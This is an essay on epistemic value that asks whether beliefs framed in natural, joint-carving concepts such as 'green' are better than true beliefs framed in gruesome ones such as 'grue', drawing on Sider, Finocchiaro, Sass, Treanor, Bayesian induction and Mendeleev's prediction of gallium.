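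Our intuitions about these examples may instead concern inquiry, not belief. Someone who thinks "green" is better placed to ask good questions about emeralds than someone who thinks "green or a penguin", and this might be all we are noticing. Sass replies that a belief can be better both in itself and for inquiry, and that Sider thinks natural beliefs are. This shows that the two kinds of value are compatible, but not that the intuition is about belief. It would help to imagine someone whose inquiries are over, such as Li Si, who on the last day of her life looks at the bracelet and thinks either that it is green or that it is grue. Finocchiaro reads Sider as holding that a person with the wrong concepts goes wrong at that moment, whatever happens next. Anyone who no longer sees much difference between Li Si's two possible beliefs has reason to think the original intuition was about inquiry.

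The extra value might also belong to the combination of truth and fidelity. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, and he called such wholes organic unities. Finocchiaro gives the example of rests in music, which may have no value of their own but can make a piece better. Similarly, a belief that has both truth and fidelity could be more valuable than one that is merely true, even if fidelity has no value on its own. Fidelity might also get its value by being part of something larger, such as understanding.

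Moore's idea would defeat Sider's claim that joint-carving has basic value, but it wouldn't be enough to defend veritism. If the combination of truth and fidelity is worth more than truth alone, and the extra value doesn't come from truth, then truth isn't the only basic epistemic value. A veritist would still have to show that a joint-carving belief is a better way of grasping the truth.

### False beliefs in good concepts

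These accounts are hard to tell apart when beliefs are true, but they differ about false beliefs. For example, suppose a true gruesome belief is worth 10 and a false one is worth −10.

| Effect of naturalness | True, natural | True, gruesome | False, natural | False, gruesome |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adds 5 to any belief | 15 | 10 | −5 | −10 |
| Adds 5 to true beliefs only | 15 | 10 | −10 | −10 |
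| Doubles the value or disvalue | 20 | 10 | −20 | −10 |

In every row, a true natural belief is better than a true gruesome one. But a false natural belief is less bad than a false gruesome one in the top row, equally bad in the middle row, and worse in the bottom row. If naturalness and truth are independent aims, as Sider suggests, the top row seems right. The middle row is a simple version of the idea that truth and fidelity form an organic unity.

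Dorr and Hawthorne argue against the top row. They agree that it is better to find out whether neutrinos have mass than to memorise a telephone directory. They then imagine having to choose between two pills. One would give you millions of false beliefs about strangers' phone numbers, and the other would give you a single false belief about whether neutrinos have mass. They think you should prefer the pill about phone numbers. If they are right, error seems to be worse when it concerns something natural.

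However, the beliefs in this example differ in more than the naturalness of their concepts. Whether neutrinos have mass is a general question about the universe, and a mistake about it could lead to many other mistakes in physics. A phone number concerns only one person's telephone. Someone might choose to be wrong about the phone numbers because the belief about neutrinos is more significant, without thinking that good concepts make errors worse. A fairer comparison would keep the subject the same and change only the concepts.

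Finocchiaro compares two mistakes that Li Si could make about the bracelet, believing that it is not green and believing that it is not grue. He thinks the first is less bad, though he admits that others may not share this intuition. Someone might object that the first is worse because it is more careless, since anyone can see that the bracelet is green, while grue is a complicated notion. Finocchiaro replies that this confuses how bad a belief is with how much we should blame the believer. Aliens who grew up with grue would find green complicated, so their mistakes about it would be easier to excuse, but he doesn't think this changes the value of the belief.

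Finocchiaro also has an argument that doesn't rest on intuitions about bracelets. In it, a scientist called Zilin believes her current theory is false, perhaps because so many successful past theories turned out to be false, and she knows the true theory is beyond her reach. If good concepts made errors worse, Zilin could improve her position by replacing the concepts in her theory with gruesome ones, because the theory would still be false but less bad. Finocchiaro thinks she should obviously keep the theory she has.

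Zilin probably should keep her theory's concepts, but there are other reasons for her to do so. She thinks the theory is false, so presumably she is only working with it and doesn't believe it. A scrambled version would be harder to use and might give her fewer ideas about where to look next. Her theory may also be close to the truth, and changing its concepts could take it further away.

Finocchiaro adds that teaching philosophy would become risky, since students who learn better moral concepts might use them to form false moral beliefs. This is less strange than he suggests. In the bottom row of the table, better concepts make the students' true beliefs more valuable and their false ones worse, so whether the lectures do harm depends on how often the students' beliefs are true. Teachers already take this kind of risk, since nobody can have false beliefs about acids without first learning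 what an acid is.

Dorr and Hawthorne's other objection concerns logical inference. Suppose someone falsely believes that electrons are more massive than protons. They can validly infer that either electrons are more massive than protons or at least one zebra wears pyjamas, and then do the same for two zebras, three zebras and so on. All these conclusions are false and less natural than the original belief. If an unnatural false belief is worse than a natural one, drawing these inferences seems to do the person great harm. Dorr and Hawthorne think a good theory of epistemic value shouldn't imply this.

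But the problem comes mostly from counting false beliefs one at a time. A veritist who ignores naturalness and subtracts 10 for every false belief would also have to say that the zebras do great harm. Dorr and Hawthorne's preferred view can avoid this result if the disvalue of the conclusions shrinks quickly enough as they become less natural. Sider could instead deny that each conclusion is a further error, on the grounds that the person's only real mistake is about electrons.

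Sass considers whether one could use false beliefs to refute the explanatory claim altogether. The argument would be that a basic value always improves whatever has it, but naturalness doesn't always improve a false belief, so naturalness isn't a basic value. Sass rejects the first premise. Pleasure may be a basic value, but taking pleasure in pain may only make matters worse. Truth may add nothing to some beliefs, such as the belief that two particular pebbles are 3 cm apart. So Sider could accept that naturalness fails to improve some false beliefs and still maintain that its value is basic. But if he said it never improves a false belief, his view would be hard to distinguish from the view that only the combination of truth and naturalness has extra value.

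He may not need to go that far, because naturalness might make some false beliefs less bad. Sass compares the belief that atoms are the most basic physical particles with the belief that corpuscles are. (Corpuscles were the tiny particles of matter in some early modern theories.) Physicists now think both beliefs are false, but the one about atoms seems less badly wrong. A defender of naturalness can say this is because "atom" is the better concept. Sass prefers to say that the belief about atoms is closer to the truth, since the particles that physicists now treat as basic include parts of atoms. Sass also agrees with Finocchiaro about the bracelet, and similarly says that the belief that it is not green seems less bad because it represents something more like the actual world. False beliefs therefore don't refute Sider, but they give him little support, because a veritist who values closeness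 to the truth can explain the same judgments.

### Three ways to explain the value away

In two of Finocchiaro's five strategies, veritists try to show that joint-carving beliefs lead to more truths or are more significant. In the other three, they try to explain why fidelity seems valuable when it isn't, or why its value is really that of some other true belief.

One of these strategies is to treat a gruesome belief as a sign that a person forms beliefs badly. If Li Si looks at the bracelet and believes that it is grue, she probably also believes that it is green. Then any value the belief about grue has comes from the truth of the belief about green. If she doesn't believe that the bracelet is green, she is ignoring what she can plainly see, and people who ignore their evidence tend to miss truths. Either way, the veritist can explain why the belief about grue seems worse without assigning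 value to fidelity.

Finocchiaro replies that Li Si might not have looked at the bracelet, and might instead have been told by Zhang San that it is grue. The veritist can answer that Li Si should then work out that it is green. But this answer doesn't work for aliens who have no concept of green. They can't yet think that the bracelet is green, so they aren't ignoring an obvious conclusion.

He also gives an example without aliens. Li Si isn't a chemist, so she believes that the bracelet is jade but not that it is nephrite. Nothing has gone wrong in how she formed this belief, so a veritist who relies on this strategy would have to say that it is no less valuable than the belief that the bracelet is nephrite. The example shows that the strategy is incomplete, but it is weaker as evidence for fidelity. The belief that the bracelet is nephrite also rules out jadeite, so a veritist could say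 that it is better because it would tell Li Si more.

Another veritist strategy appeals to hidden beliefs about concepts. Perhaps everyone who thinks in terms of green also believes that green is a joint-carving concept. The veritist can compare this with how people regard their own opinions. You would adopt somebody else's opinions if you thought they were more accurate than yours, and perhaps you would also switch to somebody else's concepts if you thought they carved the world better. A person with good concepts would then have an extra true belief about the concepts themselves, and a person with gruesome concepts would have an extra false one, so truth would explain the whole difference between them.

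Finocchiaro finds this psychologically unrealistic. Children have beliefs long before they have any idea of joint-carving. Adults can also be stuck with concepts they don't think are good. When Adam first moved to New Zealand, he couldn't help thinking in Fahrenheit, but he may have regarded this as an unfortunate habit rather than an insight into the nature of heat. A veritist might say instead that any belief involving grue implies that the world has a grue-like organisation. Finocchiaro points out that he believes the bracelet is grue, because this follows from the definition, but denies that the world is organised that way. He doesn't seem to be contradicting himself.

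This reply works less well for people who think in terms of grue. Finocchiaro arrives at his belief by way of green, whereas the aliens sort things by grue every day. They might treat a green thing seen in 2990 and a blue thing first seen in 3200 as alike, and a veritist could count this as a false belief about similarity even if they never put it into words. Children also treat things of one colour as alike without a theory of joints. To answer this, Finocchiaro would need aliens who use grue without taking grue things to be especially similar. It isn't clear that grue would then be as ordinary a concept for them as green is for us.

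The last of the three strategies is to say that fidelity has only practical benefits. Finocchiaro accepts that it has such benefits but doubts that they are its only value. Metaphysicians argue fiercely about the fundamental nature of reality, and many try hard to show that their disputes make no practical difference. He thinks this behaviour would be inexplicable if good concepts had only practical value. But it shows at most that metaphysicians value fidelity, and people can argue fiercely about things that have no epistemic value, such as the rules of a game.

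His stronger reply is that truth has practical benefits too. True beliefs help people build bridges, and metaphysicians enjoy having them. If usefulness were a reason to doubt the epistemic value of fidelity, it would also be a reason to doubt the epistemic value of truth. This is a good answer to anyone who infers that fidelity is merely useful from the fact that it is useful. But a veritist can respond that both sides agree that a false belief misrepresents the world, however useful it is, while they disagree about whether a true belief about grue fails in any way. The veritist can therefore ask what is left to explain once we have accounted for the practical disadvantages of thinking in terms of grue.

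## Whether natural categories lead to more true predictions

The most direct veritist strategy treats fidelity, like reliability, as a means to truth. Finocchiaro explains that things that are objectively alike mostly stay alike, so green things in the distant future will resemble the green things of today, while grue things may not. Someone who sorts by green should therefore reach more true conclusions about things they haven't seen than someone who sorts by grue. If this accounts for the intuition about Li Si's bracelet, fidelity needs no basic value of its own.

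### The new riddle of induction

A thing is grue if it is green and first observed before AD 3000, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue, so the same observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the two generalisations disagree about any emerald not observed before 3000, since the first implies that it is green and the second that it is blue. Nearly everyone would bet on green, but it is hard to say why they should. Goodman called this problem the "new riddle of induction".

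Probabilities make the problem clearer. In Bayesian reasoning, a person starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis, which is how likely they think it is before seeing the evidence. They then update in proportion to how strongly each hypothesis led them to expect that evidence. For two hypotheses and evidence E, the rule is:

P(green | E) / P(grue | E) = [P(green) / P(grue)] × [P(E | green) / P(E | grue)]

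Suppose someone gives "all emeralds are green" a prior of 0.1 and "all emeralds are grue" a prior of 0.001. Both hypotheses imply that every emerald examined before 3000 will look green, so the probability of that evidence is 1 under each. The odds in favor of "green" therefore stay at 100 to 1, whether one emerald has been examined or a million.

Observation can still change how probable other hypotheses are. Suppose the person gives the remaining 0.899 to the hypothesis that each emerald has a 50% chance of being green. Each green emerald observed then halves the weight of this hypothesis relative to the other two.

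| Green emeralds seen | All are green | All are grue | Each has an even chance of being green |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% | 89.9% |
| 5 | 77.5% | 0.77% | 21.8% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 0.98% | 0.86% |
| 20 | 99.0% | 0.99% | under 0.001% |

After seeing twenty emeralds, the person is almost certain that all emeralds are green, but "all emeralds are grue" has also become about ten times as probable as it was. An alien who started with the two priors swapped would now be almost certain that all emeralds are grue. No observation before 3000 could show which of them is right.

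The numbers are invented, but any others would give the same result as long as both hypotheses predict every observation so far. So the preference for green has to come from the priors. Goodman traced it to the history of the word "green", and other philosophers trace it to the naturalness of the property.

### Three ways to bring in naturalness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three versions of this idea. The first equates how projectible a property is with how natural it is, so people need less evidence to generalise about a more natural property. Green therefore counts as more projectible than grue. But electric charge is presumably much more natural than green, and a reasonable person doesn't seem to need to see fewer emeralds to be convinced that all emeralds are charged than to be convinced that all emeralds are green.

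Another version compares whole hypotheses. If induction is a search for the best explanation, and simpler explanations are better, then we should prefer "all emeralds are green" because it is simpler. The simplicity of a hypothesis might just be its naturalness. Comparing whole hypotheses seems right, because it can be reasonable to believe a claim made up of very odd concepts. Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, gives the example "all emeroses are gred". An emerose is an emerald observed before 3000 or a rose not observed before then, and gred things are green if observed before 3000 and red otherwise. Anyone who thinks that emeralds are green and roses are red should accept that all emeroses are gred. A defender of simplicity can say that this belief gets its support from those two simple generalisations.

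The third version applies naturalness directly to the priors. Perhaps the most rational set of priors is the most natural one, or perhaps, as Dorr and Hawthorne suggest, a reasonable thinker averages all the sufficiently natural sets, giving more weight to the more natural ones. For example, if one set gives "all emeralds are green" a probability of 0.2 and another gives it 0.05, a thinker who counts the first twice as heavily starts at 0.15. This version fits the Bayesian example best, but it doesn't specify how degrees of naturalness determine the weights.

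All three versions concern what it is rational to believe. A veritist who treats fidelity as a means to truth also needs people with natural categories to end up with more true beliefs. Green and grue are a poor test of this, because whenever somebody has correctly predicted that the next emerald would be green, it was also grue. Nature has so far been just as uniform with respect to grue as with respect to green, so its past uniformity doesn't favor green either. Better evidence would come from categories that led to different predictions, which people have since been able to check.

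### Eka-aluminium and gallium

In *The Periodic Law of the Chemical Elements* (1871), Mendeleev distinguished "artificial" systems, which sort the elements by a few chosen characteristics, such as whether they are metals, from "natural" systems, which group them by many chemical characteristics at once. His own table arranges the elements along rows in order of atomic weight and places chemically similar elements in the same group. He held that one could work out an element's properties from those of its neighbours in the row and in the group.

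He first applied this to indium, whose atomic weight was in doubt. Experiments showed that about 38 units of indium by weight combine with a fixed amount of oxygen, so its atomic weight had to be 38 or a multiple of 38. At 38, indium would have taken potassium's place, and at 76 there was no room for it in the second group. But at 114 it fitted into a gap between cadmium (112) and tin (118). The oxides of those neighbours led him to expect that an element in the gap would have a weakly basic oxide, as indium does. Measurements of indium's specific heat later confirmed this weight.

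Mendeleev used the same method for elements that nobody had found. Two places were empty between zinc and arsenic, and he called the missing element below aluminium "eka-aluminium". The atomic volumes of zinc and arsenic (atomic weight divided by density) were 9 and 14, so he predicted values in between, 11.5 for eka-aluminium and 13 for the other missing element. In 1875 the French chemist Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered gallium, which turned out to be eka-aluminium. The modern weight and density below come from Jefferson Lab's *The Element Gallium*, and the volume is calculated from them.

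| Property | Mendeleev's prediction for eka-aluminium | Modern value for gallium |
|---|---:|---:|
| Atomic weight | about 68 | 69.7 |
| Density relative to water | about 6.0 | 5.91 |
| Atomic volume | 11.5 | 11.8 |

All three predictions are within 3 per cent. Someone who knew only that the missing element was a metal could have said little about its density, since lithium floats on water and osmium is more than twenty times as dense as water.

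Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered gallium when he noticed a faint violet line in the spectrum of material from a zinc ore. In *About a New Metal, Gallium* (1877), he wrote that he had not known of Mendeleev's description, and that knowing it might have delayed him by leading him to search in the wrong chemical products. According to Slate's *Blogging the Periodic Table*, he later had to retract his first figures for gallium's weight and density, and the corrected ones agreed with Mendeleev. His two later density measurements were 5.90 and 5.97. But he thought gallium's low melting point, about 30 °C, was hard to reconcile with the theory.

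Mendeleev made other successful predictions, which makes luck a less likely explanation. In an 1889 lecture, he reported that he had expected the oxide of eka-silicon to have a density of about 4.7, and that the oxide of germanium, the element that filled eka-silicon's place in the periodic table, had a density of 4.703. In a footnote, he predicted an element related to tellurium with a density of about 9.3. Marie and Pierre Curie discovered polonium nine years later, and its density is about 9.4.

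In *Mendeleev's predictions*, Stewart (2018) credits Mendeleev with eight successful predictions of new elements. Five more failed, all in the part of the table occupied by the lanthanides, a series of very similar metals that don't fit his groups. Stewart counts these as one mistake repeated five times, and dismisses two others, the ether and "coronium", as irrelevant to the table. The historian Eric Scerri counts all fifteen equally and gets a success rate of about half.

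Mendeleev's mistakes arguably support the link between natural categories and true predictions as much as his successes do. His groups worked where they matched real similarities and failed where he forced elements into columns that didn't suit them. He also insisted that tellurium must weigh less than iodine because it comes before iodine in the table, but it weighs slightly more (127.6 against 126.9). An element's place depends on its atomic number, the number of positive charges in its nucleus, which usually but not always rises with atomic weight. Mendeleev had put both elements in the right groups, but he predicted the wrong weight because he thought atomic weight determined the order.

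Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, argue that chemists accepted the table as much for its fit with known facts as for its successful predictions. Why chemists accepted it matters less for the value of fidelity, because the predictions were true whether or not they persuaded anyone. Scerri and Worrall also show that Mendeleev published a table in 1869 with a question mark at atomic weight 68, six years before the discovery of gallium.

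It is harder to say how far Mendeleev's case generalises. Chemists call his groups natural partly because they have been so useful for prediction, so it isn't surprising that natural groups are useful for prediction. On accounts based on laws or property clusters, this usefulness is close to being part of the definition of a natural category, but on Lewis's view it is a further discovery.

### What children expect of natural kinds

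Good categories lead to true predictions only if people use them to make predictions. The psychologists Gelman and Markman (1986), in *Categories and induction in young children*, tested whether four- and five-year-olds do this even when appearances suggest a different answer. In one set of pictures, children had to decide whether a blackbird shared a hidden property with a flamingo, which belonged to the same category but looked different, or with a bat, which looked more like the blackbird but belonged to another category. They tended to choose the flamingo, so they were relying on category rather than appearance. Gelman and Markman (1987), in *Young Children's Inductions from Natural Kinds*, found that three- and four-year-olds also drew conclusions from category membership.

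Later studies have given mixed results. Some have found that young children go by appearance. Sloutsky (2015) reported that only adults could make inferences from categories without something to direct their attention to the category. On this view the ability develops slowly, and depends mostly on attention at first and on conceptual knowledge later. Psychologists also disagree about the role of words. A child who hears the word "bird" for both the blackbird and the flamingo might treat the shared word as one more similarity, without any idea that birds are alike inside.

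These experiments tested what people expect rather than how often their expectations are true, but they suggest how a natural category could lead someone who knows no biology to true beliefs. If a child groups blackbirds with flamingos and learns that blackbirds lay eggs, she can correctly infer that flamingos do too. If she grouped blackbirds with bats instead, as small dark things that fly, the same kind of inference would give her a false belief. If Sloutsky is right, younger children need help to use a natural category, so they benefit less often from having one than Gelman and Markman thought.

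### Safer predictions from worse categories

Finocchiaro's main objection to the instrumental strategy is that an unnatural category is sometimes safer than a natural one. Green has more fidelity than "green or blue". But suppose a geologist finds one green specimen of each of ten minerals and generalises from each. Six of the minerals are always green, three are sometimes blue, and one is sometimes red. The conclusion "all specimens are green" is then true of six minerals, while "all specimens are green or blue" is true of nine. The second conclusion is true whenever the first is, because anything green is also green or blue.

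The pattern reverses when the colour picks out the things the geologist is generalising about. If one green thing has some feature, it is safer to infer that all green things have it than that all green or blue things do, because the second conclusion covers more cases. So the safety of these inferences depends on how strong their conclusions are, which isn't the same as fidelity. Finocchiaro points out that more specific concepts don't always carve better, since "wrong on Wednesdays" is more specific than "wrong" but carves worse. He concludes that success in induction can't explain all of fidelity's value.

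A veritist can reply that "all specimens are green or blue" is safer only because it tells us less. That seems right, but the veritist would then be explaining the advantage of "green" by how much truth a belief contains instead of how many true predictions it leads to.

Finocchiaro adds that people with limited minds might make more mistakes if they used very natural concepts, for example if they tried to describe the fall of the Roman Empire using the concepts of quantum physics. A historian who thinks about legions and taxes will probably reach far more truths. This limits the instrumental value of the most fundamental concepts, but not of ordinary ones like green and jade.

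### Jade before Damour

Jade raises a different problem, for the view that rational confidence follows naturalness. Before Damour discovered that jade is two different minerals, people had no reason to treat it differently from turquoise. But if jade is a less natural property than turquoise, this view implies that they should have been less confident that "all jade can be polished with bamboo" than that all turquoise can.

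The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares these people with duplicates in a world where jadeite replaces all the nephrite. The duplicates have had the same experiences and use the word "jade" in the same way, but their word refers to only one mineral. Many philosophers accept that the two groups have different beliefs, because what a belief is about depends partly on the believer's surroundings. It is much harder to accept that the duplicates could rationally be more confident, since neither group could tell which world it was in. There would also be something irrational about being warier of jade than of turquoise for no reason.

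One response is that rationality depends on the naturalness of the concept, not of the property, and that the concepts jade and turquoise were equally natural. This response would need an account of what makes a concept natural other than its match with the world. It also separates rationality from fidelity in Finocchiaro's sense, since jade matches the world less well than turquoise whether or not anyone knows it.

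But a veritist needs fidelity only to make inferences turn out true more often, not to make them rational. Jadeite is denser than nephrite, so a carver who weighed several pieces of nephrite and predicted the density of all jade from them would have been wrong about jadeite, though the prediction might have been reasonable. A duplicate carver whose jade was all jadeite, and who generalized in the same way from a few pieces, would have been right because the concept matched the world better.

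### Projectible but not natural

Weatherson argues that the properties people can easily project are not always the natural ones. Colours are easy to project, but sharing a colour doesn't make things very similar, and colours aren't central to the laws of nature. Being an electron is highly natural, but he thinks someone who measured the mass of one electron could rationally draw conclusions about the rest only if they already knew that electrons form a natural class. He therefore distinguishes "E-natural" properties, which support inference, from "M-natural" ones, which metaphysically ground similarity and laws.

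Weatherson also compares two properties: being in a world where all emeralds are green, and being in a world where all emeralds are grue. It takes much less evidence to believe that one has the first. Yet neither property makes the things that have it resemble one another in any interesting way, since everything in such a world has it. So two properties can differ in E-naturalness without differing in M-naturalness. Weatherson draws this distinction a little tentatively, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that projectibility may belong to concepts, since people can think of a single property in several ways.

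If Weatherson is right, having concepts that match nature's deepest joints helps a thinker less than it first seemed, because the thinker must also know which concepts do so. But his claim about electrons is about what it is rational to believe. Someone who rashly assumed that all electrons have the same mass as the first one would be right, while someone who rashly assumed that everything in a drawer has the same mass as the first item would probably be wrong. Natural categories can therefore lead people to true beliefs even when they have no good reason to rely on those categories.

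### When there are no more predictions to make

For people who keep making inferences, this strategy explains why Mendeleev's groups were more valuable to a chemist than a list of metals, and why a child is better off with the concept of a bird than with one that mixes birds and bats. The value depends on use, so a chemist who only sorted the elements into groups and never asked about the gaps in the table would have gained little.

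The strategy explains much less about Li Si's two true beliefs. If a reliable thermometer and an unreliable one both correctly read 20 °C, the two readings are equally accurate. Likewise, if the concept green is valuable only because it leads to truths, it adds nothing to the truth that Li Si already has. On the last day of her life, when she has no further inferences to make, believing that the bracelet is green would be no better than believing that it is grue.

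For example, an alien that thinks in terms of grue might die before 3000 and predict only the colours of stones it will see. It will never make a mistake by expecting those stones to be grue. It goes wrong only if it forms beliefs about stones that nobody observes before 3000, such as the belief that all emeralds are grue. Without such beliefs, it has as many true predictions as a human with the concept green, so the instrumental strategy gives no reason to think it worse off.

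A veritist can accept this and say that the remaining intuition is a habit. Beliefs about green things usually lead to more truths, so people keep preferring them even when those beliefs don't. Finocchiaro could reply, as he did about practical benefits, that people's dislike of false beliefs might also be a habit.

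## Whether beliefs about natural categories contain more truth

If a veritist thinks Li Si does better to believe that the bracelet is green than that it is grue, even when she has no more conclusions to draw, the veritist has to find the advantage in the belief itself. Perhaps the belief that it is green contains more truth, even though both beliefs are true. To answer a different objection, some veritists already needed to say that one true belief can contain more truth than another, though this sounds odd because a statement is either true or not.

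### The trivial-truths argument

Treanor (2012), in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, illustrates the objection with a choice between two doors. Behind one is the truth that two particular grains of sand are a certain number of millimetres apart. Behind the other is the truth that stars form when massive clouds of molecular hydrogen collapse under gravity. Someone who wants to learn something and can open only one door should open the second. But the two statements are equally true, so it seems inquiry must aim at something besides truth, such as importance.

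Many epistemologists accept this argument. William Alston observed that if we only wanted to believe as many truths as possible, we could do no better than memorise telephone directories. Michael DePaul compared the beliefs that make up a well-established scientific theory and its evidence with an equal number of true beliefs about simple sums and passing thoughts. The scientific beliefs seem epistemically better.

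Treanor replies that the argument works only if every true sentence contains the same amount of truth. Suppose one door hides the truth that Affan has a daughter, and the other hides the truth that Affan has a daughter and a son. Everyone would prefer the second door, but this doesn't show that inquiry aims at something besides truth, because there is plainly more truth behind that door.

Grammar doesn't reliably show how much a sentence contains, so the "and" in the longer sentence doesn't establish that it is really two truths. The sentence about sand implies that one thing is a grain of sand, that another is too, and that they are a certain distance apart. Bertrand Russell thought that "Socrates is dead" combines two statements, that Socrates was alive and that he isn't alive now. So the sentence about stars may contain far more truth than the one about sand, in which case an inquirer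 who wants only truth should prefer it, just as a miner who wants only gold prefers a vein to dust.

This reply exposes a gap in the argument, but it doesn't show that the truth about stars is larger, let alone that beliefs using "green" contain more truth than beliefs using "grue". To show either, a veritist needs a way to measure truth.

### Counting, distance and similarity

Treanor (2013), in *The Measure of Knowledge*, considers three measures of how much a person knows. The most obvious is to count truths, but if there are infinitely many of them, an adult is ignorant of as many as she was at ten. Counting only the truths people know doesn't help much. Treanor imagines that Smith learns everything in a 30-volume encyclopaedia, while Jones spends his life in a windowless room pulling out a tape measure and memorising the readings. Even if Jones learns as many truths as Smith, Smith ends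 up knowing far more.

One could try to count simpler truths instead. "Francis is a bachelor" could become three statements, that he is adult, male and unmarried, and each of these might break down further. Russell and the young Wittgenstein thought this process would end in perfectly simple statements. Treanor, in *Truth and Epistemic Value*, doubts that it would. A tourist can learn from a pamphlet that Dirleton Castle is made of sandstone without learning, even implicitly, what sandstone is.

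Treanor also cites an argument by David Vander Laan that counting can't measure how alike two possible worlds are. Suppose that it is hot in one world and cold in another. For every statement Q on which the worlds agree, they disagree about "Q if and only if it is hot". They therefore have at least as many disagreements as agreements, and the same is true of any two worlds that differ at all. (Vander Laan uses "if Q, then it is hot", which produces a disagreement only when Q is true in both worlds, but that is enough for his purpose.)

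The second measure is the distance between the actual world and the least similar possible world compatible with what a person knows. The shorter this distance, the more the person knows. Learning that a shirt has an even number of threads hardly shortens it, while learning that there are electrons shortens it a lot. That ranking is sensible, but the measure has odd consequences elsewhere. Mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so learning them rules out no worlds and adds nothing by this measure. Someone who knew all the microphysical facts would also gain nothing by learning biology, if the biological facts hold in every world with the same microphysics. The measure also takes similarity for granted, because philosophers usually explain the distance between worlds as a lack of overall similarity.

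Treanor therefore proposes measuring knowledge directly by similarity, so that a person knows more the more her picture of the world resembles it. The picture can be incomplete, just as a portrait of Genghis Khan can be a good likeness without showing what year he was born. Learning a theorem can also make someone's picture more like the world, even if the theorem already followed from her other beliefs. Treanor thinks that a person who knows there is a green object under the desk knows more than one who knows only that there is a grue object there.

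We still need to explain what makes one picture more similar to the world than another. Treanor (2019), in *Perspectivalism about knowledge and error*, imagines two machines that each try to duplicate an apple. One makes a copy that only a team of scientists could tell from the original. The other makes something roughly the right size, with pebbly skin and foam-like flesh. The first copy is better, but Goodman argued that any two things share as many properties as any other two, so the number of shared properties can't explain why. Some properties must therefore count for more than others. For example, having grown on a McIntosh tree contributes more to the similarity between two apples than being smaller than a billion light years cubed.

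Treanor suggests that more natural properties, in Lewis's sense, count for more. If so, "green" contains more truth than "grue", but only because naturalness helps determine how much truth a belief contains. Goodman thought the importance of a shared property varied with people's interests. If he was right, how much a person knows would also vary with those interests. Treanor hopes to avoid this conclusion. He points out that electrons would presumably be alike even in a world without people, but admits he hasn't worked out a full argument.

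Other veritists prefer not to rely on Treanor's measure. In *Why Do True Beliefs Differ in Epistemic Value?*, Hu argues that Treanor's reply to DePaul fails and offers a different one.

### Significance as a better picture of the world

Sass develops the idea of a picture into an account of significance. Let R be everything a thinker believes, and let C(R) be a score between 0 and 1 for how completely and correctly R represents the world. A score of 1 means that R represents every fact. The significance of a true belief *p* is then the amount by which it raises the score:

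significance of *p* = C(R with *p* added) − C(R)

Suppose a thinker's score is 0.30. If one truth would raise it to 0.31 and another to 0.40, the second is ten times as significant. Sass thinks the truth that hydrogen has atomic number 1 would raise the score far more than the truth that a certain office chair is made of mesh.

A truth can be significant because it is about something large or fundamental, because it is general, or because it is especially informative. Sass gives no formula for combining these grounds, just as a moral philosopher may think freedom and well-being both matter without being able to say how much each contributes.

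A value can have several grounds without each ground having basic value. If a brain state makes someone happy, the happiness has basic value, and we needn't say that the brain state does too. Sass thinks the same is true of generality or fundamentality. Significance isn't basic either, because truth is valuable for making our picture correspond to the world, and significance is defined as how much correspondence a truth adds.

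According to *A solution, and a problem, for veritism* (2023), critics think veritists who appeal to significance have given up the claim that true belief as such has fundamental value. On Sass's definition this is partly unfair, since significance isn't something separate added to truth. But the correspondence that makes a single statement true is all or nothing, while Sass's score comes in degrees and gives some facts more weight than others. Someone could value the first kind of correspondence without valuing the kind Sass's score measures.

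Sass's best evidence comes from cases in which a less natural belief seems more valuable. Compare three truths about distance:

- Two oxygen atoms in the air are 0.01 metres apart.
- Two skyscrapers on Fourth Avenue are 50 metres apart.
- New York is 306 kilometres from Boston.

Being an oxygen atom is a more natural property than being a skyscraper or a city, at least if more fundamental properties are more natural. Yet the truth about the atoms seems the least significant of the three, and the truth about the cities the most. If naturalness alone determined how valuable a true belief is, the truth about the atoms would rank first.

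These cases refute a view that Sider doesn't need to hold. He can say that naturalness adds some value to the belief about the atoms, and that something else adds more to the belief about the cities. Practical interest may also affect our judgment. If two craters on a lifeless moon were 306 kilometres apart, few people would care, even if the craters were as large as the cities.

The account does better with concepts that contain an "or". If someone told you that a distant object was green or a cow, you would probably ask which it was. Learning that it is green rules out more possibilities, because everything green is also green or a cow, but not the other way round. The veritist can therefore say that "green" is better because it is more informative, without mentioning joints. But the more natural concept isn't always more informative. The belief that something is electrically charged and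 not part of a fish is more informative than the belief that it is charged. Unless another ground of significance outweighs the extra information, the veritist has to say that the more informative belief is better here too.

### Four possible bracelets

Grue is a harder case than "green or a cow", because not all grue things are green and not all green things are grue. Finocchiaro argues that the two concepts carry equal amounts of information. Ignoring other colours, Zhang San's bracelet could be in four possible states:

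| State of the bracelet | If it is green | If it is grue |
|---|---|---|
| Green, observed before 3000 | possible | possible |
| Green, not observed before 3000 | possible | ruled out |
| Blue, observed before 3000 | ruled out | ruled out |
| Blue, not observed before 3000 | ruled out | possible |

Each belief rules out two states and leaves two open. With more colours, each belief would still leave two open. Ten colours, for example, would give twenty states, and each belief would rule out eighteen.

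We could instead measure information by how improbable a statement is, but this needn't favour green. Suppose that 70 per cent of bracelets are green and the rest are blue, and that people will observe 90 per cent of each colour before 3000. Then 63 per cent of bracelets are green and observed before 3000, and 3 per cent are blue and not observed by then, so 66 per cent are grue. A bracelet is slightly less likely to be grue than green, so learning that it is grue gives slightly more information (0.60 bits against 0.51).

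Sass replies that a belief's significance depends on how much it improves the thinker's picture of the world, not just on how much information it contains. Believing that something is green seems to improve that picture more than believing that it is grue. This may be because there is a property of being green but no property of being grue, in which case the belief that the bracelet is grue would leave it uncertain which properties the bracelet has. This explanation requires a theory on which only some predicates stand for real properties, and Sass admits that critics may find such a theory too close to a theory of naturalness.

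Sass's other reason is that green is projectible, so beliefs about it allow generalisations that make a thinker's picture of the world more complete. But this reason relies on generalisations that the thinker could draw, which brings the veritist close to the instrumental strategy again.

Sass considers the objection that appealing to significance brings naturalness in "by the back door", and rejects it. Naturalness is supposed to play many roles in metaphysics and the theory of meaning, while significance only measures how much a belief improves a picture of the world. Some of what makes a belief significant, such as its informativeness, also has little to do with naturalness.

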